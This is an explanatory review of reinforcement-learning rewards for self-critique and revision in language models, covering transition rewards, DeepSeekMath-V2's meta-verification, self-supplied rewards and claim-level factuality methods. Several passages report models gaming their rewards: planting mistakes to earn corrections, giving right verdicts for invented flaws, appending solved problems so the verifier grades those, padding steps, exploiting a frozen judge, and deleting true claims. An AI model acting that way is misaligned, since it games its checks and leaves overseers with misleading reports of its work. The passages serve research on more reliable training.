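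A shortcut in the training may also have affected the results. To save time, the program stopped waiting once 75% of the revisions in a batch had finished and treated the rest as if the model had kept its answer. Final accuracy was 56.4% when the program waited for every revision and 53.6% when it stopped at 60%. Stopping earlier gave the model less practice at deciding whether to change an answer.

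### When switching pays

A model revises its answer without being told whether that answer is right. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, and let *q* be the probability that switching would fix a wrong answer. Switching away from a right answer always produces a wrong one.

If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, keeping the answer earns *p* on average and switching earns (1 − *p*)*q*. Switching therefore pays when:

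*p* < *q* / (1 + *q*)

ReCrit's weights give these averages:

keeping = 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*)

switching = −*p* + (1 − *p*)[*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*)]

Switching then pays when 1.1*q*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1.6*p*, or:

*p* < 1.1*q* / (1.6 + 1.1*q*)

The reward is 1.6 higher for keeping a right answer than for changing it to a wrong one, and 1.1 higher for fixing a wrong answer than for leaving it wrong.

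| Chance that a switch fixes a wrong answer | Final-answer reward: switch below | ReCrit: switch below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 1 (a yes-or-no question) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Suppose a model is 30% sure of Canberra and has an even chance of finding the right city if Canberra is wrong. A final-answer reward favours switching, which would be right 35% of the time, while ReCrit's weights favour keeping the answer. SCoRe's bonus leaves the confidence threshold for switching the same as under a final-answer reward, because a correct second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one whether the first answer was right or wrong. The same is true of the reward that led the vision-language model to plant mistakes.

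ReCrit's weights should therefore make a model slightly less likely to switch answers. Yet in the ablation, the transition reward produced nearly twice as many corrections as a final-answer reward and slightly fewer harmful revisions. A higher threshold for switching can't explain both results, so the model must have become better at finding right answers or at recognising which of its answers needed changing.

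Xu and colleagues suggest that a transition reward gives clearer training signals because the rewards within a group vary more. But some of that variation is unhelpful. Correcting a wrong answer earns 0.4 more than keeping a right one, and that difference comes entirely from the first answer, which the revision can't change. They didn't test whether a final-answer reward would work as well if they compared only revisions of the same first answer, as Tang and colleagues did with charts.

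The penalty for retained errors has a less predictable effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.5% to 5.1% of questions. Raising it further to 0.4 sharply reduced corrections and increased harmful revisions. At a *q* of 0.5, a penalty of 0.4 moves the switching threshold from 0.26 to 0.30, so the model should switch more often and make both more harmful revisions and more corrections. Because corrections fell instead, the heavier penalty seems to have made the model worse at choosing which answers to change.

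### The same score for ignorance and rationalisation

All these rewards depend only on whether the two answers are right. If a model keeps the wrong answer, Canberra, ReCrit gives it −0.1 and SCoRe gives its revision 0, whether it does so out of ignorance or rationalisation. It gets the same rewards if it changes Canberra to Sydney, which is also wrong. A model that keeps the right answer, Melbourne, because of an invented fire in Canberra still gets the full reward for keeping a right answer.

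A transition reward can still reduce rationalisation indirectly. A model that defends mistakes it could fix misses the reward for correcting them, so training will favour the attempts in which it reconsiders.

One way to get more information is to reward the model's verdict on its answer. In *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model alternates between solving a mathematics problem and checking the solution, and it stops when a check approves the answer. In one version of the training, each solution and each verdict earns 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. The model therefore gets credit for rejecting a wrong answer even if its next answer is also wrong. The verdict reward still can't separate ignorance from rationalisation, since both lead the model to approve the wrong answer.

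S²R also compares each step only with steps that had the same history of rewards. For example, if a second attempt follows a wrong answer and an accurate check, S²R compares it with other attempts in the same position. The model therefore can't make a revision look better by starting from a worse answer.

The other version rewarded only the last solution and did about as well. On seven mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 35.6% originally and 59.3% after fine-tuning on about 3,100 examples of checking and correcting. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 62.0% when it rewarded every step and to 62.4% when it rewarded only the last solution. Most of the gain came before reinforcement learning, and some of it may just reflect teaching an untuned model to answer questions properly.

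Ma and colleagues also compared checking an answer by solving the problem again with checking it without doing so. Models that solved the problem again tended to approve their first answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B approved 91% of right first answers this way, but also 43% of wrong ones. When it had learned to check without solving the problem again, it approved 83% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 2.1 with the first method and by 2.6 with the second. The second method also had the advantage for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Qwen2-7B.

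*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the analysis that comes before a revision. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the method saves wrong answers to problems that the model solves between a third and two-thirds of the time. Every five training steps, the model receives some of these answers, labeled as wrong, and writes an analysis and a corrected solution. A correct solution earns a reward of 1, but the training update changes only the probability of the words in the analysis.

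On five mathematics tests, this method raised a 7B reasoning model's average accuracy from 74.6% to 77.8%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary GRPO. When the update also covered the corrected solution, the average was 76.1%, so restricting the update to the analysis seems to have helped. A 1.5B model's average rose from 58.8% to 64.8%, compared with 62.5% for GRPO.

These scores measure question answering, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the models change right answers to wrong ones when asked to revise them. This is a concern because the correction exercises contain only wrong answers. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on wrong first answers alone, it learned to change almost every answer. The reward also depends on the corrected solution, not on whether the analysis is true, so training can reinforce an analysis that misidentifies the faulty step.

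## Rewards for an accurate critique

Transition rewards depend only on the answers. A critique reward scores the critique separately, so it can credit a model for admitting an error it can't fix, or penalise invented reasons for a right answer without penalising the answer itself. But a critique reward needs a judge, and the model will learn to satisfy that judge even when the judge is wrong.

### A proof writer that approved its own mistakes

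A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument, so checking the conclusion isn't enough. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and to judge them. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. It could improve its proofs when given outside criticism, so its main weakness was in judging its own work.

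The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. A complete proof scores 1, a sound proof with small gaps or slips scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs for them and had mathematicians score a sample. The verifier's first reward depended on how close it came to the mathematicians' scores:

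score accuracy = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier can earn this reward in full with a made-up criticism. For example, it could correctly guess from a proof's clumsy style that the score should be 0, then justify that score by citing a division by zero that isn't in the proof.

Meta-verification closes this gap. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses, then trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings by checking whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's score accuracy by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis had to do well on both to earn a high reward.

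The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. This is consistent with the verifier having previously given some right scores for invented reasons. However, the 0.96 comes from the meta-verifier, which the verifier had just been trained to score well on. New ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence.

Meta-verification is better suited to catching invented flaws than missed ones. If an analysis misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, it contains no false criticism to find, so only comparing its score with the expert's can reveal the mistake.

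### The four rewards worked out

Shao and colleagues then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an analysis with its own score. The verifier's score for the proof now took the place of the expert's. For a response in the required format, the reward was:

total = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score accuracy × meta-verification score

If each proof is either right or fatally flawed, there are four basic cases:

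| Proof | Generator's own verdict | From the proof | From the analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Right | Right | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows assume a sound analysis. In the other two rows, score accuracy is zero, so the quality of the analysis makes no difference. A generator that correctly labels its proof wrong but describes a flaw that isn't there also earns 0, because the meta-verification score is then 0.

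The generator writes its analysis after finishing the proof, when the proof's share of the reward is already fixed. Reporting a fatal flaw therefore doesn't lower that share and can earn 0.24. Some transition rewards encourage the generator to plant mistakes, but here a proof with a planted mistake earns at most 0.24, less than a correct proof that the generator wrongly calls flawed.

Meta-verification also discourages the generator from calling every proof wrong. If only 20% of its proofs were right, that strategy would average 0.8 for score accuracy. To get the reward, the generator also has to identify real flaws, which is harder than always giving the same verdict.

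Like transition rewards, this reward still can't distinguish ignorance from rationalisation. It also treats the verifier's score as correct. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw earns 0.76 instead of 1.

Another problem is that the formula gives the whole response a single score. Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, so if most responses to a problem contain wrong proofs, a correct proof with an unfounded self-criticism scores well above average. Training then makes both the proof and the unfounded criticism more likely.

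### Why the score favours extreme self-ratings

Leave meta-verification aside and suppose that a proof is either right or fatally flawed. If the generator thinks the proof has a probability *p* of being right and rates it *s*, its expected score accuracy is:

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *s*

This is a straight line in *s*, so the best rating is always at one end, 1 if *p* is above a half and 0 if it is below. A generator that is 70% sure does best to claim certainty. Replacing the absolute error with the squared error, as in the Brier score, would change that:

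| Self-rating when *p* is 0.7 | Reward from absolute error | Reward from squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek's scale allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. If a proof must be either complete or fatally flawed, 0.5 would be the best rating under squared error whenever *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75, but under absolute error it is never the only best rating. If the proof may also have minor flaws, the best rating under absolute error is the median of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For a proof with a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, a 30% chance of a minor one and a 40% chance of being complete, a rating of 0.5 earns 0.65 on average and a rating of 1 earns 0.55.

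A self-rating of 1 may therefore mean only that the generator rated the proof as more likely right than wrong. Averaging the scores from many separate analyses can recover some of the lost detail, but only if the scores vary between analyses.

### Results on competition problems

To test refinement, Shao and colleagues gave the generator its previous proof and self-analysis and asked it to fix the problems it had identified. It stopped, without using an answer key, when it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit of up to eight attempts.

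DeepSeek ran this 32 times for each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased. When the generator's own ratings were used to select one of the 32 proofs for each problem, the selected proofs scored well above the average, so the ratings helped identify better proofs. However, the scores came from a majority vote of 32 analyses by DeepSeek's own verifier, so errors that both the generator and the verifier missed would not have lowered them.

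Mathematicians marked the results of a larger search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof. The search refined the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

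These marks are much stronger evidence than the verifier's scores, but they reflect the whole system, including its heavy use of compute. Shao and colleagues don't report training a generator on the proof score alone, so it is unclear how much the 0.24 weight on self-analysis contributed.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Later work supports the case for scoring reasons as well as verdicts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by models and had experts mark the errors in each. They asked models available in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to judge the proofs. On average, the models rejected about 57% of the invalid proofs, but only 45% when their reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis. A reward based on the verdict alone would have given full credit for the other 12% or so, which the models rejected for reasons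 that didn't match the experts' analysis.

Kong and colleagues also compared the two rewards by training the same model with each and testing it on 94 new proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised the share of invalid proofs the model rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%, and rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 72.1%. The difference between the two rewards is fewer than five proofs, so it could be due to chance. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than DeepSeek's, because it could compare each analysis with an expert's notes.

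With either reward, the share of valid proofs the model accepted fell from 76.1% to about 66%. Adding more difficult examples lowered it further, to 56.8%. Most of these examples were invalid, and a critic trained mostly on flawed proofs can learn to find flaws in valid ones. Kong and colleagues raised the share to 81.4% by adding about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired.

### Judging the critique by the final answer

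Because expert marks are expensive, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, tried to infer the quality of a critique from the final answer instead. Their 1.5B model writes a step of reasoning, then a short critique with a verdict of right or wrong, then the next step. The critique reward is 1 if the last verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. This reward trains only the critiques, while a separate reward for right answers trains the whole response.

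They first fine-tuned the model on 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5, then compared reinforcement learning with and without the critique reward. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much an approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right.

| Training | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Odds multiplied by |
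|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 98.8% | 11.4% | 1.1 |
| Plus reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 95.7% | 21.2% | 1.2 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 89.8% | 42.6% | 1.6 |

The critique reward doubled the share of wrong answers that the model rejected, but the share of right answers it approved fell by about six points. The model still approved more than half of its wrong answers.

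The rewarded verdict concerns only the last step, so the reward doesn't directly check the reasons or the earlier critiques. Xu and colleagues expected the earlier critiques to become accurate anyway, because accurate ones help the model reach an accurate final verdict. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the share of faulty steps that the model caught rose from 31.6% to 57.3%. But language models disagree about what counts as a faulty step. On one test, GPT-5-mini called 19.2% of steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 called 10.1% wrong. In one example, the trained model approved the statement that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs, when the right figure is 3 million.

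Better critiques didn't improve the model's answers. The trained model answered 48.4% of questions correctly when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when it didn't. The critiques may still help readers decide which answers to distrust.

### Teaching a model to admit false answers

Training on examples, without a reward, might also teach a model to admit mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 factual questions at high-school level, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned them into 770 conversations. In each, the model answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the honest replies, so it learned to give some false answers on purpose and then to admit them.

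When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the first replies, which gave false answers, the accuracy of its admissions fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. When they left the first replies out of the training, the model practised admitting errors it had no tendency to make, and the training had much less effect on its honesty in other situations. They tested this by asking the model about instructions it had been told to hide.

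Another experiment used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. The wider gain in honesty mostly disappeared when the training examples labeled that answer false, and largely returned when they labeled it true, in line with the model's apparent belief.

This suggests that a model learns little about honesty from confessing to errors it can't recognise, though that isn't a reason to reward it for insisting on Canberra. A developer could reward admissions only when the model can refute the wrong answer if asked about it separately, the criterion Yang and Jia used to choose answers for their tests of retraction. For other wrong answers, the model would need new information before an admission meant much.

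### Critique practice that didn't help with finished answers

Learning to judge answers can improve a model's own answers without making it a useful critic of them. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on programming problems. In a fifth of the exercises, the model judged a program it was given instead of writing one, and it received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict of true or false.

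On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems, the 4B model scored 59.0% with this mixture, compared with 56.6% when all the exercises involved writing programs. The average across all the programming tests was 47.2% when one-fifth of the exercises were critiques and 45.7% when none were, but only 44.5% when all of them were.

Ruan and colleagues then had the 4B model write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and judge each program 64 times. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts brought no improvement. They conclude that practice in critique helps a model reason before it answers but doesn't enable it to assess the answer reliably afterwards. *First Try Matters* found a similar pattern for reflections in training data.

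They attribute the failure to the missing reasoning, since the critic saw only the problem and the program. That may be part of it, because a proof spells out its argument and a program usually doesn't. But two features of the training could also explain it. The programs in the critique exercises came from a different model, so the critic had little practice with its own mistakes. And a program counted as right if it passed more than 80% of its tests, which may have taught the critic to approve programs that were nearly right. Choosing the best of ten attempts often depends on telling nearly right programs apart from ones that work.

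### When a model supplies its own reward

The easiest reward to obtain comes from the model's own predictions. A self-certainty reward is higher when the model is more confident in its response. It measures how far each prediction is from giving every possible next token the same probability, averaged over the response. This reward needs no answer key, but it also reinforces confident mistakes.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that directly maximising self-certainty raised accuracy at first but then ruined the model. The method it recommends, which compares the certainty of several responses to the same question, remained stable in its tests. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), however, training with the same kind of comparison collapsed completely for a small general model on science questions, and after about 200 steps for a small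 mathematics model on mathematics questions.

Rewarding agreement among a model's answers can fail in a similar way. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 solutions to each problem and treated the most common answer as right. For a while this worked about as well as using an answer key. After 150 steps, accuracy collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward.

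If a model answers the parliament question with Canberra in ten of 16 attempts and Melbourne in six, rewarding agreement favors Canberra, and the model will probably give that answer more often in the next round. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that several kinds of self-supplied reward all had this effect, entrenching the model's first preference on a problem whether or not it was right. Accuracy rose while that preference was usually correct, then fell.

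In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable once the researchers removed the cases where the majority was wrong. This is good evidence that wrong majorities caused the collapse, but finding them requires an answer key. A small trial may also be falsely reassuring, since *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that the same method can be safe on a small set of problems and fail on a large one. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by using certainty more selectively. It reports better results than earlier methods of this type, though its feedback still comes from the model being trained.

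### Judges that the model can fool or change

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied self-scoring in models that both create and interpret images. They define capture as a rise in the model's own score while independent measures of quality fall, and distinguish two ways it happens.

In one version, the judge was a frozen copy of the model. The generator learned to exploit the judge's errors by producing clear images that didn't match the request, such as a van instead of a truck. Its score on an outside test of whether images match their descriptions fell by 7.6 points. In the other version, the generator and the judge shared trainable weights. The outside score fell by 9.4 points, and the judge's score for ranking good images above bad ones on a fixed set fell from 0.81 to 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5.

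Freezing the judge stopped the second kind of damage but not the first. As the generator changed, the frozen judge's correlation with outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own verdicts helped only briefly, and less each time. Chen and Pan got better results by freezing the judge after a short warm-up and having outside judges score about one image in 16, chosen mainly where the model's scores had drifted most. They also made the internal score harder to exploit by judging noisy versions of each image. Together these changes raised the outside score from 49.5% before training to 60.2%, whereas training with the frozen judge alone had lowered it to 44.9%.

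These are image models, and a judge of written critiques may fail differently. But the result is relevant to DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier had to keep up with an improving generator. Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on new proofs, and in the last two rounds models produced all the labels. Each label combined many analyses with meta-verification, which makes it more reliable than a single verdict. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no figure.

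Rahman and colleagues also got good results by combining many verdicts. They had a 32B model check each step of a solution 16 times, then trained a separate verifier on the majority verdicts. In 75 solutions, the majority verdict matched their hand labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A 7B model trained with this verifier averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained with an answer key. The majority vote probably worked better here than as a direct reward because the votes came from another model and the 7B model couldn't influence them.

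The 7B model still learned to exploit its rewards. It appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the verifier graded that one instead. Rahman and colleagues addressed this by allowing only one answer and nothing after it. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the model split easy calculations into many tiny steps. A different reward led it to put a whole solution into one step. Rewarding a critique for its share of true statements would encourage similar padding, because a model could surround one unsupported claim with obvious facts.

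### Questions on which experts disagree

Even in mathematics, experts have to agree on how much detail a proof needs. In one of Kong and colleagues' analyses, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and was too strict in 94 of those cases, often about omissions that mathematicians conventionally allow. If experts disagree about the answer itself, such as whether moving the capital to Canberra was a good decision, the critique has no agreed score to match.

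One option is to drop score accuracy and keep meta-verification. A judge could still check whether the critique describes the answer fairly, whether its factual claims are true and whether its conclusions follow, and would still penalise invented facts. By itself, this reward would favour short critiques that say nothing controversial, so it would also need to cover omissions, for instance by giving credit for the main considerations that experts on each side raise. Someone would have to collect those considerations, and the choice of experts would influence which objections the model learned to treat as serious.

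Another option is to train the model to predict what share of experts would accept an answer. The reward could compare the model's rating with the verdict of one expert picked at random. If 60% of the experts accept the answer, squared error favours a rating of 0.6, while the absolute error in DeepSeek's formula would favour 1 and hide the disagreement. But predicting verdicts trains the model to report expert opinion, and a majority of experts can be wrong.

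None of these experiments tested either option. When the checks don't settle a proof's score, DeepSeek's automatic labelling procedure discards the proof or sends it to an expert. Models supplied all the labels in the last two rounds, so the disputed proofs presumably dropped out of the training. Filtering questions about history or policy the same way would remove many of the cases in which a user most needs a fair critique, and the model would handle those cases with habits learned from questions with agreed answers.

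## Revising factual claims in long answers

A grader can check a mathematics answer with one comparison to an answer key, but a page about the history of Canberra contains dozens of claims, and a revision can correct some of them while making others wrong. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) collected about 77,000 long answers from Gemma 3 12B and found roughly 65 checkable claims in each. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, judged 42 of these claims supported and 15 unsupported, and couldn't determine whether the other eight were supported.

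Even a simple accuracy score depends on how it treats those eight claims. The answer is about 65% accurate if they count as errors and 74% accurate if the score leaves them out. Transition rewards designed for single answers don't fit long answers, because both the draft and the revision will usually be partly right.

### Precision, recall and a 20-claim example

Claim-level precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true, which in practice means that a checker found evidence for them. Claim-level recall is the share of the relevant true facts that the answer includes. Few questions come with a complete list of those facts, so researchers often set a target number of true claims, *K*, instead. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use these definitions:

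precision = true claims / all claims in the answer

recall at *K* = true claims / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

Suppose a draft makes 20 claims, 14 true and 6 false. One revision deletes five true claims and five false ones. Another corrects four of the false claims and leaves the rest of the draft unchanged.

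| | Draft | Revision that deletes | Revision that corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| True claims | 14 | 9 | 18 |
| Precision | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall at 20 | 70% | 45% | 90% |
| F1 at 20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| True draft claims kept | – | 9 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

A reward for precision alone would score both revisions the same, although one loses five true claims and the other gains four. Including recall separates their scores, but the result depends on *K*. With *K* at 10, F1 is 0.82 for the draft, 0.90 for the revision that deletes claims and 0.95 for the one that corrects them, so deleting half the answer now raises the score.

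Optimizing for precision also encourages a model to keep deleting claims. Removing a claim raises expected precision whenever that claim is less likely to be true than the average claim in the answer. If expected precision is 70%, for example, deleting a claim that is 65% likely to be true raises it. Each deletion raises the average, so more claims fall below it, until only the claim most likely to be true is left.

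In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a model rewarded only for factual accuracy began to write much shorter answers within a few training steps. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that models avoid errors by including less information in their answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to add reward terms for the number of supported claims and their relevance to the question.

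A stricter reward has a different weakness, because it can give an answer with one error the same score as an answer with many. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If the checker caught every error, the draft and both revisions in the example would all earn 0, because each contains at least one error. The method relies on a KL penalty to keep the model from losing its other abilities, and it trains only the first draft.

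### Check questions that hide the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) describes a prompting method meant to keep a draft from influencing its own check. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers them and then rewrites the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. If the draft says that the Australian parliament met in Canberra in 1920, the model is asked only "Where did the Australian parliament meet in 1920?" and can't copy the mistake from the draft.

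The wording of a question can still reveal the draft's answer, as in "Did parliament meet in Canberra in 1920?" On one set of list questions, precision was 19% with yes-or-no checks and 22% with open ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with statements phrased as yes-or-no questions, whether or not they were true.

Separate questions brought out knowledge that the model's drafts had missed. When Llama 65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The best version of the method raised precision on these lists to 36%, mostly by deleting names. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, and right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the right names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively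 small.

The method worked better on biographies. The last two columns here are estimates from the average precision and the average number of facts.

| Version | Precision | Facts | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, then compared with each answer | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

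Hiding the draft, which the method is best known for, added about three points of precision on this test. Comparing each answer with the draft in a further step added almost eight, and also seems to have preserved some true facts.

Later tests were less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, applied Chain-of-Verification to three Qwen2.5 models. These are the results on LongWiki, a test of long factual answers:

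| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 52.9% | 29.3% | 35.9% | 35.7% |
| 14B | 66.1% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| 32B | 66.4% | 37.5% | 45.3% | 41.0% |

Recall fell sharply and precision didn't improve. On biographies, precision rose by 3.5 points for the 7B model and 5.9 for the 32B model, but fell slightly for the 14B model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the version with the extra comparison step on Llama 3.1 in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*. It lowered the 70B model's F1 score on three of four test sets, by up to 2.5 points, and the 8B model's on all four, by 4 to 19 points. They attribute the drops to shorter answers, which had high precision but low recall. The prompts asked for as much detail as possible, which disadvantages any method that shortens answers.

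Letting the method search for evidence during the check helped, but both models did better when they simply received search results before writing their first answer. Chen and colleagues' own method checks each sentence during writing and replaces a faulty one before the model continues. It doesn't train the main model, and it raised the 70B model's F1 on one test from 64.3 to 75.9, compared with 72.7 for search results alone.

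### FactCorrector and VELI5

FactCorrector, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues at IBM published in January 2026, looks for outside evidence before it revises an answer. It splits the answer into short claims and runs a Google search for each. A language model judges which passages support or contradict which claims, and how the passages relate to one another. The method then combines these judgements into a probability that each claim is true. It treats claims below 50% as false and those at exactly 50% as unverified.

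A second prompt gives a model these claims, the relevant evidence, and instructions to correct the false claims and omit the unverified ones. The loop stops when precision reaches a target or no longer rises. By this rule, the two revisions in the 20-claim example would be equally good.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also built VELI5, a set of 17,522 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, each with an answer and a corrected version. Half of the answers are popular replies written by people, and half are deliberately false ones written by a language model. FactCorrector wrote the corrections, so they aren't an independent standard. The table shows precision on 200 of these answers and includes, for comparison, the result when a model revises from its own knowledge.

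| Model | Before | Revised from own knowledge | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 95% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 91% | 93% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% | 94% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 72% | 84% |

The original answers were the same throughout, but their scores in the first column differ because each model also did the scoring. Changing the scoring model moved precision by up to 16 points, not much less than FactCorrector's average gain of 21. The scoring also used the same fact-checking system that FactCorrector uses to decide what to change.

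Three of the four models did about as well without any evidence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar Reddit posts in training, and the deliberate errors may also have been easy to spot. Evidence mattered more on a set of answers to history questions, most of them already about 90% accurate. Revising from memory didn't raise any model's precision and cut gpt-oss-120b's by roughly 40%, while FactCorrector left precision unchanged or raised it slightly. Revision can do more damage to drafts that are already accurate, as it can to accurate single answers.

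Another test used 100 claims that were already true. A judge found that FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 60% to 87% of them, depending on the model. Revision from memory preserved 17% to 30%.

The most useful evidence is a human check of 30 VELI5 corrections, claim by claim. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the false claims, but it fully preserved only 60.9% of the true ones and lost 27.7%. The average answer contained 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so the method corrected about 1.6 false claims per answer and lost about 1.2 true ones. The automatic scores don't show this loss. Recall at *K* rose on VELI5, possibly because new true claims made up for the lost ones.

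FactCorrector works by prompting, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained the revision step by fine-tuning a 5B model on the VELI5 corrections. That model needs only one call per answer, and it improved precision on VELI5, though by less than FactCorrector did. Because it learned by imitating the corrections, it may also have learned to drop true claims.

### Rewarding coverage and truthfulness together

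Li and colleagues' knowledge-level consistency training uses reinforcement learning to reward an answer for both what it includes and whether it is true. For each training question, they sampled eight answers from the original model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, became a checklist of facts that the model was able to state. They also trained a small model on the checked claims to estimate whether a new claim is true. The reward has three main parts:

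coverage = checklist facts stated correctly / all checklist facts

checklist accuracy = facts stated correctly / (facts stated correctly + facts contradicted)

truthfulness = average estimated truth of all claims in the answer

The best version weighted coverage and checklist accuracy at 1/4 each and truthfulness at 1/2. If an answer correctly states 12 of 20 checklist facts, contradicts three and omits five, its coverage is 0.6 and its checklist accuracy is 0.8. With a truthfulness of 0.7, the weighted sum is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.35, or 0.70. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length.

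Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different parts of the reward and tested it on LongWiki and on LongFact, another test of long answers:

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 68.5% |
| Coverage and checklist accuracy | 67.8% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 79.3% |
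| All three | 68.1% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall on LongWiki, as the 20-claim example would suggest. But recall rose slightly on LongFact, so a truth-only reward doesn't always make a model omit facts. Readers might still dislike the resulting answers. A judge model preferred the truth-only model's answers to the original model's in 36.8% of LongFact comparisons, compared with 94.6% for the model trained with all three parts of the reward.

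Li and colleagues achieved much of the same effect with a simpler reward, precision plus the number of claims, starting from a different version of the model. LongWiki recall rose from 50.3% to 61.6% and precision from 53.2% to 56.8%. Their full method reached 66.3% recall and 59.7% precision.

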